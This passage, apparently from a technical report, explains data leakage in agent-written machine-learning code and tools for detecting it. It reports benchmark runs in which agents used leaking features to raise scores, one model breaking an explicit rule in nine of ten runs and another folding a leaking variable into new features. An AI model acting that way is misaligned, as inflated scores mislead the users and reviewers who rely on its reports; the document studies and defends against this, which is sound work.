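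Suppose 30 percent of the patients in a database have the condition, and 95 percent of them take the drugs, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. A model that uses only the drug column is right for 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.98 = 97.1 percent of patients. For new patients who haven't been diagnosed or treated, the same model always predicts "no" and misses every case.

A hidden test set does little to expose this leak. Its rows usually come from the same database, with the same column filled in, so the graded score would also be about 97 percent. To find the leak, someone has to know when each column was recorded, and the data often doesn't include that. Kapoor and Narayanan don't subdivide this type of leakage because deciding whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject.

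### Features computed from the target

The Spaceship Titanic case belongs here. The column to predict, "Transported", records whether a passenger on a fictional ship ended up in another dimension. One way to leak it into the features is:

```python
df["group_rate"] = df.groupby("group")["Transported"].transform("mean")
train, valid = train_test_split(df)
```

For a passenger travelling alone, the group's average Transported value is that passenger's own label. The test file has no Transported column, so the script has to fill the feature with something else, perhaps a constant. The model has learned to rely on a feature that no longer carries the same information, so it can perform worse on the test data than a model trained without that feature.

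This fits the result Nam and colleagues report, in which test accuracy fell by 6.9 points while validation accuracy rose by 4.9. A graded score exposes a leak like this immediately. Without one, the user sees only 87 percent accuracy, which is not high enough to look suspicious.

This leak can occur even when the data is split correctly. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, includes an example where each person's average outcome becomes an input. The example correctly keeps all of a person's records in the same part of the cross-validation, but the average for each validation row is still calculated partly from the outcome the model has to predict.

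Target encoding, a common technique, can leak in the same way. It replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. This is legitimate if the average uses only training rows and excludes the row's own label. If the script computes the average on all the rows, each row's label has a weight of 1/c in the average used as that row's input, where c is the number of rows in the category.

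Replacing each category value with the average outcome of its rows leaks information about the answer if the average includes the row being predicted. When few rows share a value, this leak can produce a good score even if the category is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose two outcomes, coded 0 and 1, are equally common, and each value of an unrelated category appears in two rows. Half the time, the two rows have the same outcome, so the average is 0 or 1 and reveals the answer. Otherwise the average is 0.5 and the model has to guess. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent, compared with 50 percent from guessing alone.

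*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured this by adding a random category to eight datasets. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the leaked encoding raised AUROC by 5.9 points (0.059) on average when categories had about two rows, 2.9 points with five rows and 0.6 points with fifty. These effects are smaller than in the invented example, partly because Sharma's encoding pulled small categories towards the overall average. The models also had real inputs, and on five of the eight datasets they already had AUROCs above 0.95.

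### Selecting features before the split

```python
best = SelectKBest(k=100).fit(X, y)            # uses every label
knn = KNeighborsClassifier(n_neighbors=1)
cross_val_score(knn, best.transform(X), y)     # leaks
cross_val_score(make_pipeline(SelectKBest(k=100), knn), X, y)   # correct
```

In a well-known textbook example of leakage, 50 samples are split into two equal classes, and each sample has 5,000 random numbers unrelated to its class. Every model's true error rate is therefore 50 percent. The analyst selects the 100 variables that correlate best with the labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a model that gives each sample the class of its nearest neighbour. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validation error was 3 percent.

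With 50 samples, the correlation between a random variable and the labels has a standard error of about 0.14. The best 100 of 5,000 variables are the top 2 percent, so their correlations are all larger than about 0.33 in size, purely by chance. The validation samples were used to select these variables, so the chance correlations appear in those samples too. In the textbook's simulation, the selected variables had an average correlation of 0.28 with the labels in a random ten samples, where it should have been zero. Combining 100 such weak correlations produces a classifier that looks almost perfect in validation. When the selection is redone inside each fold, as in the last line of the code, the average correlation in the held-out samples returns to about zero.

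Real data can give similar results. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 analysis of gene-expression data with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 variables. Cross-validation after variable selection gave error rates close to zero, but the error on samples held out from the start was 15 to 20 percent higher. In one case, the cross-validation error was zero even after the researchers had scrambled the labels.

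Brain imaging has the same combination of few people and many variables. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three traits from brain scans of about 400 to 600 young people. For attention problems, a sound analysis gave a correlation of only 0.01 between predictions and measurements. Selecting the variables on all the data before splitting it raised the correlation to 0.48. For age, which the scans predict well, the same leak raised it only from 0.80 to 0.83. An earlier version of the paper, *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, mentions a high-profile article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. That article's model had no predictive power once other researchers removed this leak, and the article has since been retracted.

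An agent on a benchmark doesn't have the test labels, so it can't use them to select features. In the noise example, the graded score would be around 50 percent, and the gap between it and the validation score would be obvious.

### Scaling and filling in missing values

Some preparation steps use all the rows but none of the labels. Nam and colleagues give an example from their agent's code, which pooled the training and test rows and replaced missing values with the median of the pooled column. In simplified form:

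```python
all_df = pd.concat([train_df, test_df])
all_df["Age"] = all_df["Age"].fillna(all_df["Age"].median())
```

Computing a column's median from all the rows is improper, because the test rows should play no part in preparing the training data, and the agent's leakage checker rewrote the code to use only the training rows. But including the test rows usually makes little difference, and the median leaks nothing about the answers. If the column has 10,000 roughly normally distributed values and the script leaves out 2,000 of them, the median typically moves by about 0.6 percent of a standard deviation.

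In two studies, preprocessing the data before the split raised the score little or not at all. Sharma found that AUROC fell by 0.01 points on average when the script scaled the variables before the split, and by 0.11 points when it filled missing values with a pooled median. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested a series of such steps on up to 2,047 datasets, and none raised the score by as much as half a point. Combining scaling, encoding and compression on the full data gave a slightly lower score than the correct procedure.

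Steps that don't use labels can still bias a validation score if they are done before cross-validation. The textbook with the noise example allows one such step, keeping the variables that vary most. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) dispute this in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showing that filtering by variance, merging rare categories and rescaling can all bias the result, upwards or downwards.

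Filling in missing values can also inflate a score far more than a pooled median does. A median puts the same number in every gap, but more elaborate methods predict each missing value from the row's other columns. If the label is one of those columns, every filled value contains information about the label. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four, the only four that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression. One of the four had filled the gaps in its training and test data together, and two had misused a dataset with gaps already filled. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of the four papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

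### Related records on both sides of the split

```python
train, valid = train_test_split(frames, test_size=0.1)   # ignores frames["person"]
```

The inflation is easiest to calculate for exact duplicates. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 rows, the model's true accuracy is 80 percent, and 200 of the rows have copies in the training data that the model has memorised. The model gets all 200 right, plus 80 percent of the other 800, which is 640. The reported accuracy is 840 / 1,000 = 84 percent.

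If a is the true accuracy and d is the share of validation rows the model has memorised, the reported accuracy is a + d(1 − a). Weak models therefore gain the most. If 20 percent of the rows are memorised, a true accuracy of 60 percent is reported as 68 percent, and 95 percent as 96 percent. Rosenblatt and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated 20 percent of the people in their data. The correlation between predicted and actual values rose by 0.28 for attention problems, which their models predicted poorly, and by 0.04 for age, which they predicted well.

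Duplicates can also make an agent choose the wrong model, because some models memorise more than others. In Sharma's experiment, copying 20 percent of the test rows into the training data raised AUROC by 2.55 points for random forests, which are flexible enough to memorise individual rows, and by 0.65 points for logistic regression. Suppose 20 percent of the validation rows have copies in the training data. If a forest with a true accuracy of 78 percent memorises every copy and a simpler model with a true accuracy of 80 percent memorises none, the forest scores 82.4 percent and the agent chooses the less accurate model. The user can correct for exact duplicates without retraining by scoring only the validation rows that have no copy in the training data.

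Records that are merely related, such as several scans of one patient or recordings of one speaker, are harder to deal with. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, examines a 2021 paper on recognising hand and body signals from a drone. The paper used video of six people and reported about 99 percent accuracy after a 90/10 split. Varga concludes that the researchers most probably pooled all the video frames and split them at random, so the model was tested on people who were also in its training data. The proportions support this, because if each person contributed equally, one person's frames would make up about 17 percent of the data, too many to fit in a 10 percent test set. The reported accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model would recognise signals from strangers, which a rescue drone has to do.

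Whether having the same or related people in the training and test sets counts as leakage depends on the intended use. If a phone only has to recognise its owner's gestures, the owner's data should be in both sets. The overlap may also matter very little. When Rosenblatt and colleagues allowed members of the same family to be split between the two sets, the correlations rose by at most 0.02, or 0.04 in a sample consisting only of twins.

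A hidden test set reveals this leak if none of its patients or speakers appear in the training data. If the organisers also split the data at random, the graded score is inflated in the same way as the validation score.

### Future data used to predict the past

```python
df["last_hour"] = df["count"].shift(-1)   # wrong: this is the NEXT hour
train, valid = train_test_split(df)       # wrong: random hours
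```

Each of these lines is enough to cause leakage. In pandas, shift(1) fetches the value from the previous row and shift(-1) fetches the value from the next, so adding a minus sign gives the model data from the future. The second line is the mistake described earlier for the bicycle contest, where the model learns from the hours before and after the one it has to predict.

Roth compared random splitting with walk-forward evaluation, which trains on earlier rows and scores later ones, with training sets of the same size for both. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, random splitting raised AUROC by 2.3 points on average, but it raised the score on only 57 percent of them. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no exploitable pattern over time, the average difference was −0.6 points. The largest effect, 12 points, was on a 20,000-row sample of a credit card fraud dataset.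 On the full dataset of about 284,000 rows, the effect was 1.3 points.

A test set from a later period than the training data reveals the leak, but one drawn at random from the same period doesn't, and some benchmarks draw theirs that way. Shifting a column in the wrong direction, so that each row contains the next hour's value, is easier to catch if the column is the target, because the test file doesn't contain the target's future values. If the column is an input such as the weather, the test file contains the next hour's value too, so both the validation and test scores will be too high.

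### Validation rows in the training data

```python
X, y = RandomOverSampler().fit_resample(X, y)     # copies the rare rows
X_tr, X_va, y_tr, y_va = train_test_split(X, y)   # copies land on both sides
```

When one class is rare, scripts often copy its rows until the classes are equal in size. This is fine after the split if only training rows are copied, but doing it before the split creates duplicates in data that had none and changes the class balance of the validation set. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new rows by interpolating between existing ones. Roth compared the two methods on 777 datasets and found that they inflated scores by practically the same amount.

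Leakage can also happen between steps of a long agent run. Suppose an agent trains a model on a random 80 percent of the rows and saves it, then later combines it with a new model but splits the data with a different random seed. On average, 80 percent of the new validation rows were in the saved model's training data. If the saved model has memorised those rows and its accuracy on unseen rows is 80 percent, it will score 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 96 percent. If a script instead retrains its final model on all the labelled data and scores it again on the old validation rows, all of those rows were in the training data.

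These leaks are accidental, unlike an agent's deliberate use of evaluation labels. A hidden test set exposes them because its rows were never in the training data.

### How large the leaks are

Sharma made 600 paired comparisons, each between a run with one leak and a run without it on the same split. Roth did much the same on a larger scale. Both measured the change in AUROC, shown here in points.

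| Leak | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling before the split, 50 rows | | +24.7 |
| Oversampling before the split, 2,000 rows | | +6.9 |
| Target encoding on all rows | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Feature selection on all rows, many features per row | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| Feature selection on all rows, few features per row | | +0.1 |
| Copies of 20% of the test rows in training | +1.5 | |
| Random split of data with real timestamps | | +2.3 |
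| Random split of related records (one dataset) | | +1.0 |
| Filling gaps with a pooled median | −0.1 | |
| Scaling on all rows | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of these averages are small next to the 13-point gap in the Spaceship Titanic case, and they poorly predict the effect on any single dataset. In Sharma's experiment, target encoding added 9.8 points on survey data about extramarital affairs and nothing on a wine dataset where the score without leakage was already 0.997. Both studies used tabular data with two classes and mostly standard models, and neither measured the effect of variables recorded too late, which can raise a score to 100 percent.

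The effects of several leaks in one script can't simply be added up. Roth combined four leaks, and in 92 percent of datasets the total effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A leak can even lower the score. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used all the data to remove the influence of background variables from the scans, the correlations fell by up to 0.09, so the reported result understated the model's performance.

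## Checking agent-written code for leakage

The same leak can add ten points on one dataset and nothing on another, so nobody can correct a score by subtracting a typical amount. Someone has to find the leak, and the four main ways to look for one each depend on different information.

| Check | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the code | The script | Potentially any leak visible in the code | Leaks that depend on facts about the data, and an unknown share of the rest |
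| Static analysis | The script and a list of how library functions treat rows | Feature selection, scaling or oversampling before the split; shared rows | Variables recorded too late, related records, wrong time order |
| Provenance check | The source of every feature and the time each source became available | Late variables and features built from them | Bad splits, false declarations, wrong times |
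| Refitting | A suspect feature and time to train again | How much of the score the feature supplied | Any leak nobody suspects |

### Asking a language model to read the script

MLE-STAR, described by Nam and colleagues, checks every script for leakage before running it, using up to two calls to a language model. In the first call, the model receives the whole script and copies out the block that prepares the validation and test rows. It also answers "Yes Data Leakage" or "No Data Leakage", after considering whether the script trains only on training rows and whether the other rows influence training in some other way. If the answer is no, the script runs unchanged. If it is yes, MLE-STAR prompts the model to correct the block, replaces the old block with the new one, and then runs the script, which prints a score.

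This check takes little compute and needs no special tools, but it has several weaknesses. The second prompt states that the leak exists, so a false alarm leads the model to rewrite sound code. The correction covers only the extracted block, so a leak elsewhere, such as where the script combines several models, may survive. Neither prompt describes the task or the data, so the model has to guess from a column's name when it was recorded, which is easy for "takes_bp_drugs" but impossible for "code_17". The same language model also writes the scripts, so it may miss its own mistakes when checking them.

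Nam and colleagues support the checker with two examples and give no error rate, so it is unclear how many leaks it misses or how often it alters a correct script. The first example is the script that used a pooled median, a nearly harmless leak. The second is the Spaceship Titanic failure, which happened with the checker switched off, so it is good evidence that agents need a check but not that this checker would have caught the problem.

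*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that build clinical prediction models, provides a rough error rate for a different model. The team asked qwen2.5-14b, a small open model, to judge 22 modelling decisions. On leakage, it agreed with their rule-based checker on 19 of them (86 percent). The model judged descriptions of the decisions rather than code, and the correct answers came from the team's own rules. A current frontier model would probably do better.

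### Tracing data through the code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić (2022) describe their tool as, to their knowledge, the first static detector of leakage in data science code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative accuracy test. It presents a detector for notebooks, the documents of code and output in which data scientists do much of their work.

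Their tool follows each dataset from the line that loads it to the lines that train and score a model, and labels the library functions along the way. A function that handles one row at a time, such as one that fills gaps with a fixed value, is harmless. A function that combines rows, such as a mean, can carry information from one row to another. A function that copies rows can put the same record on both sides of a later split. The tool then raises an alarm in three situations:

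- The training data and the evaluation data share rows.
- The training data contain something computed partly from evaluation rows.
- The script has no evaluation data that it used only once.

To measure the tool's accuracy, one of the researchers searched 100 random GitHub notebooks for leaks by hand. The tool ran on 94 of them and found 40 of the 59 leaks, a recall of 67.8 percent. Only one of its 41 alarms was false, a precision of 97.6 percent. Yang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 92.9 percent, but a tool that never raised an alarm would have scored 79 percent, because there were only 59 leaks in 282 decisions (three possible leaks in each of 94 notebooks). The researcher also made some errors in the hand search and corrected the labels for seven notebooks after comparing them with the tool's results.

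So the leaks this tool reports are almost always real, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the code has none. Some of the reasons it misses leaks apply especially to agents. Six of the 19 missed leaks involved unsupported libraries. The tool supports three machine-learning libraries, and users can add more, but the three don't include LightGBM, which appears in MLE-STAR's printed output. Another three misses involved models that a notebook saved to a file and loaded again, and leaks can pass between the steps of a long agent run in the same way. The tool also analyzes one script at a time, so it can't detect that an agent has scored fifty scripts on the same validation rows.

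The analysis takes about three seconds per notebook, fast enough to run on every candidate. Yang and colleagues ran it on 107,603 GitHub notebooks and found at least one leak in 29.6 percent. Among the most popular solutions to two Kaggle contests, 56 percent leaked by preparing training and test data together. Language models have presumably learned from a lot of code like this.

The tool assumes that a split separates the rows properly, so it would miss a mistake like this one:

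```python
train = df.iloc[:cut + 1]
test = df.iloc[cut:]        # row number "cut" is in both
```

In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković describe a newer analysis that tracks row ranges and catches this. They define a script as free of leakage if changing any one row of the original file can affect the training data or the test data, but never both. For example, a file might have four rows with the values 3, 9, 9 and 9, the first two for training and the last two for testing. Rescaling them together to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the first value changes to 9, all four are equal and rescaling gives 0, 0, 0 and 0. Changing one training row has also changed both test rows, so the script leaks.

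On 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle contests, the analysis raised 27 alarms, and data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them correct, a precision of 93 percent. The earlier version by Subotić and colleagues found only 10 of those 25. The two false alarms came from the name "fit_transform", which scikit-learn uses both for a function that mixes information across rows and for one that harmlessly converts labels to numbers.

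The data scientists judged only the alarms, so recall is unknown, and it may well be low. The 25 leaks came from at most 16 notebooks, less than 1 percent of the collection, while Yang and colleagues found leaks in more than half of their Kaggle notebooks. Differences between the collections probably don't explain the whole gap. Urban and colleagues prove that their method misses no leak of this kind in a simplified programming language, but the actual program handles only part of Python and relies on a list of functions that mix rows, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

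Some tools also offer to repair the leak. In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, an extension for the code editor VS Code, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added automatic fixes to the analysis by Yang and colleagues. They did not measure its detection accuracy separately, and they tested it with three users. One fix moves the split above the preparation steps, which is usually right. Another fix, for scripts that have used their test rows repeatedly, inserts a call to load new test data, which the user then has to find. In the printed example of that fix, the last line would stop with an error because it passes the new rows to the model without the feature selection used to train it. Code that has been repaired automatically should therefore be rerun and checked again.

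Static analysis can't measure how much a leak matters. Scaling before the split is among the most common causes of an alarm, although it usually barely changes the score. Both research teams also exclude leaks that depend on what the data mean, such as a variable recorded too late or a random split of time-ordered rows. The newer tool would probably flag the group average in the Spaceship Titanic sketch, because its list of row-mixing functions includes "groupby". If the script computed the same average after the split, on training rows only, the tool would miss the leak, even though each row's own label would still feed into its input.

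### Tracing each feature to its source

A program that checks only the code can detect that a column called "length_of_stay" goes into a model, but not that its value is still unknown on the day a patient arrives. A provenance check adds this information by recording which source columns each feature comes from and when each source became available.

LeakBench has a simple version of the rule. Every task has a prediction time t_pred, and every source column j has a time tⱼ at which its value becomes available. The availability label is

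Aⱼ = 1 if tⱼ ≤ t_pred, and 0 otherwise.

A feature built from several columns gets the lowest label among them. For example, a "risk score" computed from age (1) and length of stay (0) has the label min(1, 0) = 0, so the check rejects it. A feature with no declared sources also counts as unavailable. Without this rule, an agent could hide a late variable inside a new feature by not declaring the feature's sources. In an early test, a Claude model folded a leaking variable into some count features, and the rule caught it.

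The task in LeakBench is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Bao and colleagues use three sources of data.

| Data | Admissions | Deaths | Time of prediction | Columns that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic hospital records | Computer-generated | about 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, one US centre | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Laboratory values from the whole stay, procedures, length of stay |
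| Records from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission | Later diagnoses, procedures, length of stay |

The Chinese data originally covered 14 hospitals, and the team left out two with implausibly low recorded mortality. The labels depend on the task as well as the column. A blood test taken ten hours after admission is legitimate in the MIMIC-IV task but would be leakage in a model that predicts at admission.

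The check depends on the accuracy of these labels. In the Chinese data, a diagnosis marked as present on admission counts as available at admission. But hospitals generally complete such records at discharge, and the doctors may have identified the condition days after the patient arrived. A model that uses the diagnosis code could therefore be using information learned after admission, and the check would pass it. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no outside clinicians have validated their labels for the real data. The check also relies on the sources the agent declares, so it passes a feature if the agent falsely lists only harmless ones. When the agent writes code, LeakBench can reduce this risk by extracting the sources from the code that ran.

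Tracing whole columns is also too coarse for some features. The target column is never available at prediction time, so the rule would reject the Spaceship Titanic feature. But it would also reject correct target encoding, which averages the target over training rows only. To tell the two apart, a program has to trace rows as well as columns.

### Refitting without the suspect feature

The effect of a feature suspected of leakage is the drop in score after removing it and retraining with the same split, model type and settings. If there are no other leaks, the new score estimates C from the earlier breakdown, the score with leakage removed.

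A large drop in the score doesn't prove that the feature leaks, because removing an important legitimate feature can have the same effect. A leaking feature can also cause only a small drop. If two columns both reveal the answer, the score barely moves when the script removes one of them, so it should remove all the suspect columns together. If the agent tuned its settings with the leak in place, refitting gives a slightly pessimistic estimate, since other settings might suit the remaining features better. If the leak is in the split, there is no column to remove, and the user has to rerun the script with a correct split.

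On LeakBench's synthetic data, removing the leaking columns lowered one agent's AUPRC from 0.45 to 0.27. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of flagged patients who die) over all levels of recall (the share of deaths the model flags). Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the death rate, here 0.08. In the main experiment on the same data, AUROC differed by only about 0.06 between leaking and leak-free models.

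An invented example with 10,000 patients, 800 of whom die, shows why the two metrics react so differently. A sound model flags 400 of the deaths and 920 of the 9,200 survivors. A leaking model flags the same 400 deaths but only 276 survivors. AUROC depends on the share of survivors flagged, which falls by only 7 percentage points, from 10 to 3 percent. Precision rises from 400 / 1,320 = 30 percent to 400 / 676 = 59 percent, because it reflects how many survivors are flagged compared with deaths, and when deaths are rare, even a small share of the survivors is a comparatively large number.

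Bao and colleagues tuned the synthetic data generator to match a leak they had measured in an earlier study of real patients, so the exact size of the drop on the synthetic data is not an independent finding. The real data are better evidence. On MIMIC-IV, the leak raised AUPRC by 0.38 and AUROC by only 0.07. On the Chinese records, a model built by a small code-writing agent had an AUPRC of 0.28 with the leak and 0.14 without it.

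Having the agent optimise AUPRC instead of AUROC doesn't help much. Bao and colleagues tried this with forward selection, a simple procedure with no language model that repeatedly adds whichever feature raises the validation score most. With either metric, it chose every leaking column in all ten runs. The first leak entered at step 2.6 on average with AUPRC and step 2.8 with AUROC. The AUPRC of 0.45 also didn't look wrong until it could be compared with the 0.27.

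### What agents did when told the rule

Forward selection cannot distinguish legitimate columns from leaking ones, but a language model might infer which columns are legitimate or follow an instruction about them. Bao and colleagues tested this on the synthetic data with agents that explored the data in Python and then chose their features. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used a leaking feature.

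| Instruction | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Also: predict at admission, use nothing later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Also: a checker will look for leakage | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | | |
| Feedback from the checker, with a chance to revise | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | | |

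The results in the first row are partly the fault of these agents' instructions, which didn't specify when the prediction would take place. Bao and colleagues call this a misspecified objective and don't attribute intent to the agents. The second row is more worrying for the August models, because DeepSeek V3 broke an explicit rule in nine runs out of ten.

In September, adding a one-sentence rule to the prompt removed the leak from every run of both models. The newer models may explain the change from August, but the interfaces and settings also changed, and the team has no full logs of the August runs. Each cell also has only ten runs, and with 0 leaks in 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true leak rate extends up to 31 percent. The September DeepSeek result comes from a second batch, run after 9 of 20 runs in the first gave no readable answer and the team raised the step limit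 from five to eight. In the first batch, none of the eight readable runs with the rule leaked either.

Claude Fable 5.1 used no leaking feature in any of six runs, three with the rule and three without. It first confirmed that the late columns would raise AUROC, then left them out because they would not be known at admission. These runs used a chat interface with different tools, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. They still show that an agent told only to maximise a score does not always use leaking features.

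### Why filtering by name fails

A simpler defence is a list of forbidden column names. Bao and colleagues tested one by renaming the columns and leaving the data unchanged. One version used meaningless names, such as "f_01", and another gave the leaking columns legitimate-sounding names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. Forward selection still chose the leaking columns in all ten runs of each version, because it uses the data in the columns rather than their names. The name filter detected the leak in all ten runs with the original names and in none with the new ones. It also missed a leaking column that had been incorporated into a new feature called "composite_risk".

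The provenance check caught every case, but this was almost guaranteed because it uses the same availability labels that define a leak. Its perfect score on 90 test cases constructed by the team was almost guaranteed for the same reason.

Column names matter for language models too. A small agent, again based on qwen2.5-14b, chose a leaking column in three of five runs with the original names. With the new names, it chose one in all five runs that produced a usable answer, while another five runs produced none. Five runs are too few to establish much, but the result is plausible because an agent can only follow the rule "use nothing recorded after admission" if it can tell which columns the rule covers.

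When the user already knows which columns become available too late, the most direct solution is to delete them before the agent sees the data. In LeakBench, this gave a leak-free model with an AUPRC of 0.292, compared with 0.277 when the provenance check removed the flagged features afterwards and the model was refitted. Bao and colleagues object that deletion requires someone to list the forbidden columns in advance. This objection seems weak, because the provenance check needs an availability label for every column, which amounts to the same list. The check is more useful when the agent can draw on other tables or when a column is legitimate for one purpose but not for another.

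### What feedback from the checker achieved

In the last row of the table, a program checks the agent's decision against the rules and returns the result, and the agent then revises. A separate experiment tested how much information the feedback has to contain. Each version of the feedback had three runs with qwen2.5-14b, all starting from a submission with three leaking features.

| Feedback | Runs cleared of the leak | AUPRC without leaking features |
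|---|---|---|
| None, only another try | 0 of 3 | 0.273 |
| Only that the check failed | 0 of 3 | 0.332 |
| The principle, with no feature named | 3 of 3 | 0.226 |
| The names of the offending features | 3 of 3 | 0.261 |

Agents that received the principle or the names fixed the problem in one round, at a cost of about 400 tokens. Those that received neither had three rounds and never did. The agents that had to work out the offending features themselves also removed some legitimate ones in two of the three runs, which explains their lower AUPRC. (The figures in the first two rows come from refitting without the leaks, since those agents never removed them.)

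When the feedback lists the leaking features, the agent does little more than follow instructions, which ordinary code can also do. A simple program that dropped the flagged features and refitted the model also removed the leak in all ten runs, so Bao and colleagues conclude that this task didn't need the language model's revision. They suggest that such revision could help with problems no fixed rule can express, but they haven't tested this on current models.

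Errors in the checker carry over to the result. When the team made the checker miss 20 percent of leaks, a leak remained in 6 of 10 runs. That is roughly in line with the 49 percent (1 − 0.8³) expected by chance if the checker misses each of three leaking columns independently with a probability of 0.2. When the checker wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound features, the program dropped 0.7 of them on average.

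LeakBench also checks for other faults, such as poorly calibrated probabilities and results that hide differences between hospitals. Published guidelines support the principles behind these checks, but the team set the numerical thresholds itself, and a study comparing the rules with expert judgement is still under way. The leakage check doesn't cover preparation steps inside the agent's code, such as scaling on all rows, so it complements static analysis rather than replacing it.

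### When an instruction is enough

Every task description should state the moment of prediction and forbid the use of later information. This takes one sentence, and adding it in the September runs reduced the number of leaks from ten to none. That sentence and a quick look at the final list of features may be enough for a current model if the columns are clearly named and the decision is easy to reverse. They may also be enough if a test set from a later period, without the late columns, will soon provide a graded score.

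An executable check is worth the effort when column names are unclear, when the agent builds features in several steps, or when people will act on the predictions before anyone can test them on new cases. It is also worthwhile for long searches. Suppose an instruction reduces leakage to 2 percent of scripts, independently of one another. MLE-STAR can score up to 51 scripts in a run, so the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵¹ = 64 percent. If the leak raises the score, that script is also more likely than the others to be selected. Checking only the selected script is enough to reject a bad score, but the agent may already have spent hours refining a script that leaks. Checking each script before its score enters the comparison prevents this, and static analysis and provenance checks are usually fast enough to run that often.

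## Correcting for selection among many candidates

An agent can compute the right metric on the right rows, avoid every leak and still report a score that is too high, because it reports the score of whichever candidate did best. This is selection bias, the main part of C − D in the breakdown. It can occur without any mistake in the code, so checking the winning script won't reveal it. A user can estimate the size of the bias or get a score that wasn't used to choose the candidate.

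### The best of 100 equal candidates

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 rows and an agent tries 100 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 80 percent. Their scores will vary by chance around 80 percent, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points. Any single candidate's score is unbiased, since it would average 80 percent over many validation sets. But the largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 83.2 percent on the validation set and about 80 percent on new data.

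In general, the average excess is about

m(k) · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of validation rows, p the true accuracy, k the number of candidates and m(k) the average of the largest of k standard normal draws.

| Average excess in points, true accuracy 80% | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rows | 4.4 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 rows | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 rows | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
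| 1,000 rows, errors correlated at 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Using more rows reduces the excess a lot, although halving it takes four times as many. Trying fewer candidates helps less. With 1,000 rows, cutting a search from 1,000 candidates to 100 lowers the excess by only about a point, and it may also remove the best model.

The last line of the table is closer to what agents do, because an agent mostly edits its best script, and the new version tends to fail on the same hard rows as the old one. If two candidates with 80 percent accuracy have errors correlated at 0.9, only one of them is right on about 32 rows in 1,000, compared with 320 if their errors were independent. The correlation multiplies the excess by √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32, the same reduction as having ten times as many rows. The luck that all the candidates share still affects the score, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points,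 but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Anyone with the candidates' saved predictions can estimate the excess directly. If d is the average share of rows on which exactly one of two candidates is right, the excess is about m(k) · √(d/2n). For MLE-STAR's 51 scripts and 1,391 validation rows, the excess would be about one point if d were 5 percent. Selection on a set of that size can't plausibly explain a thirteen-point gap like the one in the Spaceship Titanic case.

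All of this assumes that the candidates are equally good, so that the search achieves nothing. If their true accuracies instead vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest scorer of 100 candidates will score about 5.9 points above the average candidate, given 1,000 rows and independent errors. About 4.2 of those points are a real improvement, which makes the winner much better than most of the others, and the remaining 1.7 are luck.

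### A bound for the worst case

Those figures are averages, and they depend on how similar the candidates are. A bound that holds for any fixed list of candidates takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality covers one candidate chosen in advance: the probability that its score on n rows differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The union bound then adds up this probability over all k candidates, which is valid whether or not their errors are correlated. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the result as

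Pr(at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n)). For 100 candidates and 1,000 rows, that is √(8.29/2,000) = 0.064. So with 95 percent confidence, none of the 100 scores, including the winner's, is off by more than 6.4 percentage points. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 4.3 points for one to 8.0 for 10,000. It is wider than necessary here, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, a true accuracy of 50 percent.

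### When later candidates depend on earlier scores

The bound assumes that all 100 settings were chosen before any were scored, so it doesn't apply to AIDE, MLE-STAR or any other agent that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Such an agent's 100th candidate depends on the previous 99 scores, and therefore on the validation labels, so those labels are no longer a fresh sample for judging it.

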